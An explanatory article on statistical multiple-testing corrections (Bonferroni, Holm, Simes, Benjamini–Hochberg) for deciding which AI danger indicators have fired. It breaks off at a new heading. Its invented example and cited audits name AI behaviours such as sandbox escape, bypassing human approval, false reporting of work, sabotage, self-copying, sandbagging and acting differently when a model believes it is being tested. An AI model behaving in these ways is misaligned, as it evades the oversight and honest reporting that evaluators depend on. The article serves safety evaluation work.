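# Deciding which AI danger indicators have fired: multiple testing and false discovery rate control under dependence

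## Why many danger indicators need a joint error rule

When an investigator runs many statistical tests at once, some usually come out positive by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. It is familiar in fields such as brain imaging, where a single study may test thousands of points in the brain, and evaluators of AI systems now face it too. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff and outside testers measure dozens of abilities and behaviours that could do harm, and someone has to decide which measurements show a real problem.

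Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report published alongside the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes an automated audit of behaviour with 60 metrics. Sixteen concern character traits such as warmth, or the reliability of the audit itself. The other 44 cover undesirable conduct, including helping with chemical weapons and refusing requests out of excessive caution.

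A danger indicator is a measurement that an evaluator uses to judge whether an AI system has a particular dangerous capability or tendency. A single danger can require several indicators. For example, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path towards misuse, and measures three stages of that path: the hazardous knowledge the model reveals, how well it resists repeated attempts to persuade it, and how usable its answers are once it complies.

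### Testing a single indicator

The simplest indicator is a count of how many times the system does the dangerous thing in n trials. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a recent example, the share of audit transcripts in which a model internally treats the situation as a test and acts on that belief. Anthropic put this share at 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

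Such a share is an estimate, and a fresh batch of trials would give a somewhat different one. To allow for this, the evaluator fixes a threshold rate θ₀ and states a null hypothesis: there is no danger of this kind above the threshold, so the system's true rate is at most θ₀. If x of the n trials are successes, the one-sided p-value is the probability of seeing x or more when the true rate sits exactly at the threshold:

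$$p=\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,\theta_0^{\,k}\,(1-\theta_0)^{\,n-k}$$

The test is one-sided because only high counts are evidence of danger. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a system tries to break out of a sandbox (an isolated test computer) in 18 of 200 trials. A 5% rate would produce 10 attempts on average, and the formula gives p = 0.012.

By definition, a p-value falls at or below any number t with probability at most t when the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator can therefore choose a level α in advance and flag the indicator whenever p ≤ α. Flagging means rejecting the null hypothesis and declaring that the indicator has fired. With α = 0.05, 200 trials and a 5% threshold, the evaluator flags the indicator at 16 or more successes. A system whose true rate is exactly 5% reaches 16 about 4.4% of the time, and a safer system does so less often. The p-value is the probability that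 a system at the threshold would produce at least as many successes as were observed, not the probability that the system is safe.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and in practice they may not be. An individual p-value can then be too small, regardless of how many tests are run. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, pooled repeated runs across the same scenarios and acknowledges that this makes its tests too lenient. As a check, the study repeated the analysis with 100 random seeds, each time keeping one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of the 16 comparisons that were significant after correction, 13 remained significant under every seed.

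### Ten indicators on one system

Consider an invented evaluation of one AI system, with ten indicators and α = 0.05. The sandbox test above is indicator D.

| | Indicator | What counts as a success in one trial | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exploit writing | The system writes a working attack on a software flaw | 0.0004 |
| B | Approval bypass | It takes an action reserved for human approval without asking | 0.0021 |
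| C | False reporting | It claims to have finished work that it did not do | 0.0061 |
| D | Sandbox escape | It tries to leave its isolated test computer | 0.012 |
| E | Pathogen advice | It gives usable help with a dangerous microbe | 0.023 |
| F | Sabotage | It deliberately damages the work it was given | 0.041 |
| G | Self-copying | It tries to copy itself to another machine | 0.12 |
| H | Manipulation | It wins over a simulated user with a claim it knows to be false | 0.31 |
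| I | Sandbagging | It deliberately underperforms on a test | 0.55 |
| J | Fraud help | It helps a simulated user to plan a fraud | 0.83 |

Six of the p-values, A to F, fall below 0.05. An evaluator who tests each indicator separately at the 0.05 level will flag all six. For each indicator, the risk of a false flag is at most 5% if its null hypothesis is true.

These risks accumulate. Suppose that all ten null hypotheses were true, that the tests were independent, and that each had exactly a 5% chance of a false flag. The chance of no flags would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one. Correlation changes this figure. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that the chance of at least one false positive among m tests lies between α and mα. For ten indicators, that is 5% if the false flags always occur together and 50% if no two ever do. The average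 number of false flags is 0.5 per evaluation in all these cases, because averages add up regardless of correlation.

The evaluator therefore needs a rule for the whole list of indicators. The rule can limit either the probability of raising any false flags (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of raised flags that are false (the false discovery rate). Either choice sets a stricter standard for a single indicator than p ≤ 0.05.

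### What published evaluations report

Few of the most influential public documents apply such a rule. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions per model for its audit and published the average score on each metric with a 95% confidence interval. The audit section describes no correction for the number of metrics. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, so about three misses are expected among the 60 metrics for each model. Anthropic attaches no formal flags to these scores and presents them mainly as a way to compare models, but comparing any two models still requires judging which of 60 differences are real.

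OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers many categories of harm. Its sections on safe responses, image inputs and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) give 95% intervals for some results but mention no correction for multiple testing. In one place, OpenAI reports that the model handled hateful image requests less safely than its predecessor, but calls the decline not statistically significant. A standard correction would not change that conclusion, since it only makes significance harder to reach, but it could change conclusions about apparent changes elsewhere in the card.

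Convention partly explains the omission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its summary checklist covers the number of test items, measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It doesn't cover how many tests the developer ran or how the developer accounted for that number. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists uncorrected multiple comparisons among the threats to a study's validity, and gives the example of a trial with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups. Testing every outcome in every subgroup would take 48 tests, which at α = 0.05 would produce an average of 2.4 false positives if there were no real effects.

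Research papers are often more careful, but they use different methods. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests on models trained to flatter users less and treats them all as one family. After a correction that controls the false discovery rate, 77 remain significant. *Mind the GAP* uses a stricter correction, testing each of 18 planned comparisons at a significance level of 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven ways of handling a set of p-values, including leaving them uncorrected.

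*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) turns the same reasoning towards missed dangers. The study assumes that its audit will catch any new type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in a sample of size N. Its authors fixed in advance the largest number of new types they would allow for, M, and an overall error budget of 0.05. They then looked for the smallest prevalence θ* at which a type would fall short of ten appearances with probability at most 0.05/M:

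$$\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\theta_*)<10]\le \frac{0.05}{M}$$

The sum of at most M such probabilities is at most 0.05, so if the assumptions hold, the audit has at least a 95% chance of catching every new type as common as θ*. The guarantee depends on the authors having set M before seeing the results, since a limit chosen afterward could always be made to fit.

### One test for the whole list

Before asking which indicators have fired, an evaluator can ask whether any has. The hypothesis under test is then the global null, which states that every indicator's null hypothesis is true at once. R. J. Simes proposed a convenient statistic for it in 1986. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, multiply each by m, divide it by its rank, and take the smallest result:

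$$S=\min_{1\le i\le m}\frac{m\,p_{(i)}}{i}$$

Here p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value. The evaluator rejects the global null when S ≤ α. In the example, indicator A gives 10 × 0.0004 / 1 = 0.004, B gives 10 × 0.0021 / 2 = 0.0105, and C gives about 0.020. The values keep rising to 0.83 for J, so S = 0.004, which is well below 0.05.

The case of two tests shows why dividing by rank is legitimate. Suppose both null hypotheses are true and the two p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the pair is a random point in a square of area 1. Simes's test rejects if both p-values are at most α, or if the smaller is at most α/2. The first region has area α². The second adds two rectangles, in each of which one p-value is at most α/2 and the other is above α. Their combined area is 2 × (α/2) × (1 − α) = α − α², so the total is exactly α. This calculation relies on independence, and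 under some kinds of correlation the true error rate can exceed α. That does not matter in the example, because the minimum comes from the smallest p-value alone, and the probability that any of ten true nulls yields a p-value of 0.0004 or less is at most 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004, however the tests are correlated.

So at least one indicator has fired, but the test does not identify which. If B to J all had p-values of 0.5, S would still be 0.004. Although A, the exploit-writing indicator, produced the minimum, the guarantee covers only the statement that at least one of the ten null hypotheses is false. This result may be enough to justify delaying a release, but it is little help in choosing a remedy, because containing sandbox escapes requires different work from blocking pathogen advice.

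### Why the indicators are correlated

All ten indicators describe one model, and dangerous traits tend to be correlated across models. *ProactBench* (2026) compared scores on established benchmarks across 16 models. All 15 pairs of benchmarks were significantly correlated, and 13 remained so after the strictest correction. But across twelve models, Jin and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations, between 0.33 and 0.56, among their three stages of misuse.

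These figures concern the true levels of different models, but an error rule depends on whether the chance errors in one evaluation of one system move together. There are good reasons to think they do, and the first is shared material. In Anthropic's audit, a judge model scores every transcript on nearly all the metrics, whatever the transcript is about. If the investigator model happens to push unusually hard in some sessions, several metrics will rise together. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* makes a similar point about its 166 tests. It considers positive correlation plausible because tests within a run share questions and a starting model, but it does not measure that correlation.

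Prompts and scaffolds are another common cause. A scaffold is the software around a model that breaks up its tasks, passes it information or lets it act. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, along with a smaller experiment on question format. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on a bias benchmark and 19.6 on a sycophancy benchmark, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 9.2. One choice of format can therefore push some indicators up and others down. The direction of an effect can also differ between models. Under a scaffold that splits each task among several workers, Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 became 18.8 points less so.

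The automated judge can also correlate the results, because a single language model often scores every indicator. The judge that Jin and colleagues used ranked models in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them 23.8 and 18.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on two of the measures. Gringras found that replacing the judge with a keyword-based scoring rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A constant upward bias in scores also makes the individual p-values wrong, and correcting for the number of tests will not fix them.

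An evaluator can rarely determine how strong the dependence is. Ten indicators form 45 pairs, and even all 45 correlations would not fully describe how the ten behave together. Shared transcripts help somewhat, because the evaluator can see which scores rise together within them. But if an evaluation uses one judge and one scaffold throughout, the evaluator cannot tell from it how the results would shift with a different judge or scaffold.

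Dependence between tests can make many simultaneous false flags far more likely. Suppose again that all ten null hypotheses are true, each with a 5% chance of a false flag. If the tests are independent, six or more p-values will fall below 0.05 about three times in a million evaluations. Now suppose that in one evaluation out of twelve a shared fault pushes six randomly chosen indicators below 0.05, and that no p-value falls below 0.05 otherwise. Each indicator still has exactly a 5% chance of a false flag (1/12 × 6/10), so each would look sound if tested alone. Yet the evaluator would see six flags, as in the example, in more than 8% of evaluations of a harmless system. The safest course is to allow for arbitrary dependence, which means assuming nothing about how the results are correlated, but this usually lowers the chance of flagging real dangers.

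## Controlling the chance of any false alarm

Holm's (1979) *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* set the standard for controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of any false flag. This probability must stay at or below α no matter which or how many null hypotheses are true.

A guarantee that covers only the global null is much weaker. Simes suggested a way to get from his global test to individual hypotheses: find the largest rank i at which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/m, and flag the i indicators with the smallest p-values. When every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, this rule raises a false flag with probability at most α. Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, worked out what happens with 100 independent tests when 50 null hypotheses are true and the other 50 are so plainly false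 that the rule almost always flags them. The obvious cases then loosen the threshold for the rest to at least 51 × 0.05/100 = 0.0255, and the chance of at least one false flag is about 72.5%. (The same rule, under the name Benjamini–Hochberg, controls the expected share of false flags instead.)

### Bonferroni's correction

The simplest way to control the FWER is to divide α by the number of indicators, m, and flag an indicator only if its p-value is at most α/m. The proof uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, then

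$$\Pr(\text{at least one false flag})\le\sum_{i\ \text{true}}\Pr\!\left(p_i\le\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)\le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m}\le\alpha$$

Bonferroni's correction is valid however the tests are correlated, because the union bound holds for any events. In the earlier example, a shared fault pushed six of a harmless system's ten p-values below 0.05 in one evaluation out of twelve. Even with that fault, each p-value is 0.005 or lower at most 0.5% of the time, so the correction raises a false flag in at most 5% of evaluations.

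In the running example the threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Exploit writing (A, 0.0004) and approval bypass (B, 0.0021) fall below it, and false reporting (C, 0.0061) is slightly above it. The ten shares of α need not be equal, as long as they add up to 0.05 and the evaluator fixes them before seeing the results. For example, an evaluator who worries most about pathogens could give that indicator 0.014 and the other nine 0.004 each.

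The bound is exact only in the worst case, which Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, identify as the one where no two false flags ever occur together. Assuming independence rules out this odd kind of dependence but barely loosens the threshold, and a much looser threshold requires positive correlation. For ten independent tests, the exact threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.00512 instead of 0.005. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains that rare independent events hardly ever coincide, so they behave almost as if they excluded each other.

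### Holm's step-down rule

Bonferroni's correction divides α by m, although only the m₀ true null hypotheses can produce false flags. The evaluator does not know m₀, but Holm's procedure can recover some of the lost power. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m. If it is at or below that threshold, the evaluator flags the indicator and compares the next p-value with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the evaluator stops and leaves all the remaining indicators unflagged.

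| Step | Indicator | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, exploit writing | 0.0004 | 0.05/10 = 0.00500 | Flag |
| 2 | B, approval bypass | 0.0021 | 0.05/9 = 0.00556 | Flag |
| 3 | C, false reporting | 0.0061 | 0.05/8 = 0.00625 | Flag |
| 4 | D, sandbox escape | 0.012 | 0.05/7 = 0.00714 | Stop |

The proof starts with the union bound. The probability that any true null hypothesis has a p-value of α/m₀ or less is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every true null hypothesis has a p-value above α/m₀. In that case, when the procedure reaches its first true null hypothesis, every indicator it has already flagged has a false one. There are only m − m₀ false null hypotheses, so at least m₀ indicators remain, counting the current one, and the threshold at this step is at most α/m₀. The current p-value is above that threshold, so the procedure stops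 without a false flag. Like Bonferroni's correction, the proof uses only the union bound and the validity of each separate p-value, so it holds under arbitrary dependence.

Each flag makes the next one easier to raise, and Goeman and Solari explain why this is legitimate. When setting the next threshold, the evaluator may assume that all earlier flags were correct. If one of them was false, a family-wise error has already occurred, and further false flags cannot make that error any more probable.

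Holm's thresholds are never below α/m, so his step-down rule flags everything that Bonferroni's correction flags and sometimes more. Holm calculated the gain for ten independent tests in which four effects were absent, four were very large and two were moderate. The probability of detecting both moderate effects was 0.439 with Bonferroni's correction and 0.565 with Holm's rule. Holm concluded that his rule should replace Bonferroni's correction wherever people used the correction for testing. Holm's rule does not give narrower confidence intervals, however, so a developer who publishes an interval for every metric and wants all the intervals to contain their true values simultaneously still needs Bonferroni's correction.

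The results of both methods depend on which indicators the evaluator lists. C's p-value was 0.00015 below its threshold. With an eleventh, unremarkable indicator on the list, the third threshold would have been 0.05/9 = 0.00556, and C would not have been flagged. A developer could therefore hide a real danger by padding the evaluation with harmless tests, which is a good reason to settle the list before anyone sees results.

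Evaluators can use looser thresholds when hypotheses are logically linked. Comparing five models with each other on one indicator takes ten pairwise tests. If any pair differs, at most six pairs can still be equal, which happens when four models match and the fifth differs. After the first flag, the evaluator can therefore use 0.05/6 instead of 0.05/9. Hommel credits this refinement to Juliet Shaffer.

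### From a global test to single indicators

The Simes test showed that at least one of the ten indicators had fired, but not which. The closed procedure, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976, turns any such global test into decisions about single indicators. The analyst tests the global null of every group of indicators at level α, from the full list down to each indicator alone. The analyst then flags an indicator only if the global null is rejected for every group that contains it.

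One of the groups the evaluator has tested contains exactly the indicators whose null hypotheses are true, though the evaluator does not know which group it is. The procedure can falsely flag an indicator only if it rejects this group's global null. That null is true, so the test rejects it with probability at most α. The procedure therefore controls the FWER at α, however the group tests are correlated, because the bound depends only on this one test.

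The closed procedure is the same as Holm's rule when the group test is Bonferroni's correction. To see why, suppose the evaluation had covered only indicators C, E (pathogen advice) and G (self-copying). The test rejects a group's global null if the smallest p-value in the group is at most 0.05 divided by the group's size.

| Group | Smallest p-value | Threshold | Global null rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
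| C, E, G | 0.0061 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| C, E | 0.0061 | 0.025 | Yes |
| C, G | 0.0061 | 0.025 | Yes |
| E, G | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes |
| C | 0.0061 | 0.05 | Yes |
| E | 0.023 | 0.05 | Yes |
| G | 0.12 | 0.05 | No |

The tests reject all four groups containing C and all four containing E, so the procedure flags both. It does not flag G, because the test of G alone does not reject. Most of these tests are redundant. C has the smallest p-value, and its strictest threshold is α/3, for the full list. If C meets that threshold, it also meets the threshold for every smaller group that contains it. The tests then reject every group containing both C and E, so E only has to meet α/2, for the pair E and G. G then only has to meet α, on its own. Holm's procedure uses these same three thresholds in the same order.

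Holm's rule reaches the same decisions as testing every group of indicators, but with far fewer comparisons. Ten indicators form 1,023 groups, and Holm's rule needs at most ten comparisons. Nguyen and Wang (2026) prove this equivalence for any number of hypotheses in *Statistical process control via p-values* and apply it to monitoring a process with several measurements. In their application, a global test raises the alarm, and Holm's rule then identifies which measurements have moved.

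Hommel built a different procedure by using the Simes test for every group, and gave an example with ten p-values in which Holm's rule flags one hypothesis and the new procedure flags three. On the running example, both flag A, B and C. The closed procedure is more powerful than Holm's rule, but it has the Simes test's weakness under some kinds of correlation. It can also indicate that at least one indicator has fired without identifying which. With p-values of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.9, the Simes test rejects the global null for all three indicators, but the closed procedure flags none of them. Holm's rule avoids this because it flags at least the indicator with the smallest p-value whenever its global test rejects.

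Every method that controls the FWER, including these two procedures, is a special case of closed testing. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and then extends the principle to the false discovery rate.

### Estimating the correlation by resampling

Holm's rule protects against the worst possible dependence even when the actual dependence is mild. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) describes an extreme case in which m tests form B independent blocks and the tests within each block are duplicates. Bonferroni's correction then holds the FWER to about αB/m instead of α. If ten indicators formed two such blocks and α were 0.05, the FWER would be about 1%, and a per-test threshold of 0.025 would be strict enough.

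In 1993, Westfall and Young proposed estimating the right threshold from the data. For example, an audit might score 500 transcripts from a new model and 500 from its predecessor on the same 44 metrics. For each metric, the null hypothesis is that both models' scores have the same distribution. The evaluator first computes the 44 real p-values. A program then shuffles the model labels among the 1,000 transcripts, recomputes all 44 p-values, and records the smallest. After 1,000 shuffles, the evaluator sets the threshold to the largest value that has no more than 50 of the recorded minimums at or below it.

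When the program shuffles the data, it keeps each transcript's 44 scores together, which preserves the correlation between metrics. When many metrics rise and fall together, the smallest of 44 p-values behaves like the smallest of a much shorter list, so the p-value threshold goes up. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 tests, Meinshausen and colleagues found that this method had between 20% and 250% more power than Holm's rule. The largest gains came with many tests and high correlations.

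The method asks more of the data than Holm's rule does:

- The evaluator needs the individual transcripts, with every indicator scored on each. An audit like Anthropic's fits this well. Ten p-values from ten separate sets of trials do not.
- Shuffling must leave the joint distribution of scores unchanged for the metrics whose null hypotheses are true. If the two models faced different scenarios, or different judges scored them, the labels are not interchangeable. Repeated runs of one scenario have to move as a unit.
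- The usual proof also assumes subset pivotality: the p-values of the true null hypotheses must have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. This would fail if, for example, a real tendency to sabotage changed how the remaining metrics vary together. Goeman and Solari show that certain shuffling schemes control the FWER exactly without that assumption, provided that the second condition holds.

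Label shuffling also requires two groups to compare. The null hypotheses in the running example concern fixed threshold rates, so there is no second group. An evaluator could instead redraw transcripts at random from the existing ones (the bootstrap), but this generally controls the FWER only approximately, with better accuracy as the sample grows. Neither technique can detect a constant bias in the judge.

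### When the strict standard fits, and what it costs

The FWER suits decisions in which a single false flag does serious damage. If any flag halts a deployment, the FWER for a harmless system is the probability of an unjustified halt, and Holm's rule keeps it to at most 5%. If one of the dangers is real, halting is warranted anyway, but the rule still ensures that, with probability at least 95%, all the flagged dangers are real. This is valuable when each flag commits a team to months of repair work or leads to a public accusation. The rule does not limit the chance of missing a danger, which can be the more harmful mistake.

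Missed dangers become more common as the list of indicators grows. Suppose the sandbox test again has 200 trials and a threshold rate of 5%, and the system's true rate is 10%, twice what the evaluator will accept.

| Indicators on the list | Bonferroni threshold | Escape attempts needed for a flag | Chance of flagging this system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 16 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 20 | 53% |
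| 100 | 0.0005 | 22 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 25 | 14% |

Holm's rule barely changes these figures when real dangers are few, because its first threshold is the same and the later ones rise slowly. If the running example's ten p-values were part of a list of 100 indicators and the rest were unremarkable, Holm's rule would flag only A, and on a list of 1,000 it would flag nothing. More trials can restore the lost power. With 1,000 indicators, about 650 trials per indicator would bring the chance of flagging this system back to 86%, but the evaluator would need 650,000 trials in all.

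The same loss occurs with real data in genetics. In lecture slides on high-dimensional data, Breheny describes a leukaemia study with 7,129 tests. Of these, 2,071 had p-values of 0.05 or less, whereas about 356 would be expected if every null hypothesis were true. Only 260 remained significant after Bonferroni's correction, so the correction probably discarded many real effects.

Controlling the chance of any false alarm is often stricter than a first screening needs. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* gives the example of a brain-imaging data set with about sixteen thousand tests, where one or two wrongly highlighted points would do little harm. Similarly, an evaluator who uses flags only to choose which of 1,000 indicators to examine more closely may prefer to limit the expected share of flags that are false.

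## Controlling the expected share of false alarms

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false flags instead of the chance of raising any. Let R be the number of flags in an evaluation and V the number of those that are false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of the flags that are false. It counts as 0 when there are no flags, since an evaluator who raises none has made no false claim. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this proportion:

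$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The FDR is never larger than the FWER. When V is 0, the FDP is 0, and when V is 1 or more, the FDP is at most 1. The FDR, which is the average FDP, therefore cannot exceed the probability that V is at least 1, which is the FWER, so Holm's rule also controls the FDR. Under the global null, every flag is false, so the FDP is 1 whenever there is any flag, and the two rates are equal. The FDR falls below the FWER when some dangers are real, and the gap tends to widen as the number of real dangers grows.

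### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) applies Simes's rule to individual indicators. It finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at or below iα/m, then flags that indicator and every one ranked before it. In the running example, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

| Rank | Indicator | p-value | Threshold | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
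| 1 | A, exploit writing | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | B, approval bypass | 0.0021 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | C, false reporting | 0.0061 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | D, sandbox escape | 0.012 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | E, pathogen advice | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | F, sabotage | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | G, self-copying | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | H, manipulation | 0.31 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | I, sandbagging | 0.55 | 0.045 | No |
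| 10 | J, fraud help | 0.83 | 0.050 | No |

BH flags A to E, two more than Holm's rule. The evaluator works down from the largest p-value, so an indicator can miss its own threshold and still be flagged. If D's p-value had been 0.022, above its threshold of 0.020, BH would still have flagged it, because E meets the threshold at rank 5.

Benjamini and Hochberg also explain the rule in terms of the expected number of false flags. If the evaluator flags every p-value at or below some cutoff t, that number is at most mt. Dividing mt by the actual number of flags gives a rough upper estimate of the share that are false. BH uses the cutoff that produces the most flags while keeping this estimate at or below α. A cutoff at E's p-value gives 10 × 0.023 / 5 = 4.6%, and a cutoff at F's gives 10 × 0.041 / 6 = 6.8%, which is too high. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) retells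 a story by the statistician John Tukey about a psychologist who ran 250 tests and was pleased to find 11 significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average, so the estimated share of false findings is over 100%.

The original paper applies BH to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Among 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events, three are significant under Bonferroni's correction and four under BH. The fourth is the reduction in deaths, whose p-value of 0.0095 is below its BH threshold of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133. The gain in power can be large. In a simulation with 32 independent tests of effects that were all real, Bonferroni detected 42% of them on average and BH detected 65%.

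### Why the procedure works

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result by induction. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a shorter proof that leaves out one indicator at a time. This proof assumes that the p-value of each true null hypothesis is independent of all the other p-values.

An indicator i whose null hypothesis is true adds 1/R to the FDP if BH flags it and nothing otherwise. But R depends on pᵢ. To remove this dependence, we replace pᵢ with 0, leave the other p-values unchanged, and run BH again. The new number of flags, Rᵢ, depends only on the other p-values, so it is independent of pᵢ.

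BH flags indicator i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αRᵢ/m, and in that case R = Rᵢ. Here R is the largest k for which at least k p-values are at or below αk/m, and Rᵢ is the same quantity computed with pᵢ lowered to 0. Lowering pᵢ changes these counts only at thresholds below pᵢ. If BH flags i, then pᵢ ≤ αR/m, so the counts at rank R and above stay the same and Rᵢ = R. Conversely, if pᵢ ≤ αRᵢ/m, the counts at rank Rᵢ and above are the same with the original pᵢ, so R = Rᵢ and BH flags i.

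The expected contribution of indicator i to the FDP is therefore

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{1}{r}\,\Pr\!\left(p_i\le\frac{\alpha r}{m}\right)\Pr(R_i=r)\;\le\;\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{\alpha r}{m}\,\Pr(R_i=r)=\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

Independence is what allows the two probabilities to be multiplied. Adding up the contributions of all m₀ true null hypotheses gives

$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\frac{m_0}{m}\,\alpha=\pi_0\alpha$$

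where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true.

The factor r cancels because a longer list makes a false flag more likely but reduces its share of the list in the same proportion. Suppose the system is harmless on pathogen advice (E). With E's p-value set to 0, the ten results produce five flags, so the threshold for its actual p-value is 0.025. A harmless indicator gets that low at most 2.5% of the time, and it would then make up a fifth of the list, so its average contribution is at most 0.025/5 = 0.005. With eight flags, the threshold would be 0.040 and E would make up an eighth of the list, which again gives 0.005.

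When the p-values of the true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the FDR is exactly π₀α. An evaluator who sets α at 5% and tests ten indicators, half of them harmless, gets an FDR of 2.5%. The evaluator can't simply raise α to use the rest of the permitted error, because π₀ is unknown. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) reviews many methods that estimate π₀ from the data and relax the thresholds accordingly. These methods tend to gain power when many dangers are real but lose it when few are, a loss that a closed version of BH avoids.

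### An average over many evaluations

An FDR of 5% is an average over many evaluations, and the share of false flags on any one list (the FDP) can be very different. Suppose that five of ten indicators measure real dangers and are certain to fire, and that the other five are harmless and independent, with evenly spread p-values. The FDR is 2.5%. About 86% of evaluations contain no false flags, so their FDP is zero. In the other 14%, at least one flag in six is false, so the FDP is at least 17%.

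Benjamini and Hochberg considered more demanding targets and found that no useful procedure could meet them. On a harmless system, any flag at all makes the FDP 1, so a procedure that ever raises flags cannot keep the FDP low every time. The same problem rules out controlling the average FDP among evaluations that raise at least one flag, which is what someone holding a list of flags would most like to know. BH controls this average only after multiplying it by the probability of raising a flag:

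$$\mathrm{FDR}=\Pr(R>0)\times\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\,\middle|\,R>0\right]$$

The difference matters to an organisation that mostly tests harmless systems. Suppose it runs ten independent indicators on each of 100 systems, of which 90 are harmless and ten are so obviously dangerous that they always trigger a flag. At α = 0.05, BH will flag about 4.5 of the harmless systems and all ten dangerous ones. Nearly a third of the flagged systems will then have only false flags, even though the FDR is at most 5% for every system.

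An evaluator who wants a firmer guarantee can control the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the FDP is above a chosen limit. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes this as less conservative than controlling the FWER. For short lists, however, the two may not differ, because with a 10% limit and fewer than ten flags, a single false flag exceeds the limit.

### Reporting only some of the flags

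Readers of a safety evaluation rarely want every flag. A biosecurity team may ask for only the biological ones, and the FDR guarantee for the full list does not carry over to that subset. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) cites a 2001 result by Finner and Roters that selecting a subset of the flags can raise the FDR above its nominal level.

The increase can be severe. For example, a list might have 50 independent indicators, 40 of which measure real dangers and are certain to fire. The other ten are biological, and the system is harmless on all of them. The FDR of the full list is only 1%, because a fifth of the null hypotheses are true. But the 40 true flags raise the threshold for the next flag to 41 × 0.001 = 0.041, and the chance that at least one biological indicator fires is about 34%. Any biological flag is false, so the FDR of the biosecurity team's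 list is also about 34%.

Controlling the FWER avoids this problem. If a list contains no false flags, no part of it does either, so the evaluator can drop flags freely after using Holm's rule.

Leaving out flags that look redundant can also raise a report's share of false alarms. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) studies hypotheses that form a tree, such as a classification of diseases from general to specific. Researchers often run BH on the whole tree and then report only the most specific findings. If a general null hypothesis is true, so are all the specific ones below it, but a specific one can be true when the general one is false. Keeping only the specific findings therefore tends to raise the share of false ones, which doubles from one-sixth to one-third in the paper's toy example. A safety report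 would run the same risk if it dropped a general flag for biological misuse and kept only the flags for particular kinds of help.

Their solution, Focused BH, requires the evaluator to choose the filter before seeing the results. For each cutoff t, the evaluator divides mt by the number of flags that remain after filtering, rather than before, and uses the largest cutoff at which this ratio is at most α. When the p-values are independent, the method controls the FDR for any filter that depends only on which indicators fired. It can be conservative. With 50 indicators and a filter that keeps only biological flags, a lone biological flag would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. If the evaluator had instead planned a separate analysis of the ten biological indicators, that flag would have needed a p-value of 0.005 or less.

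### Padding the list

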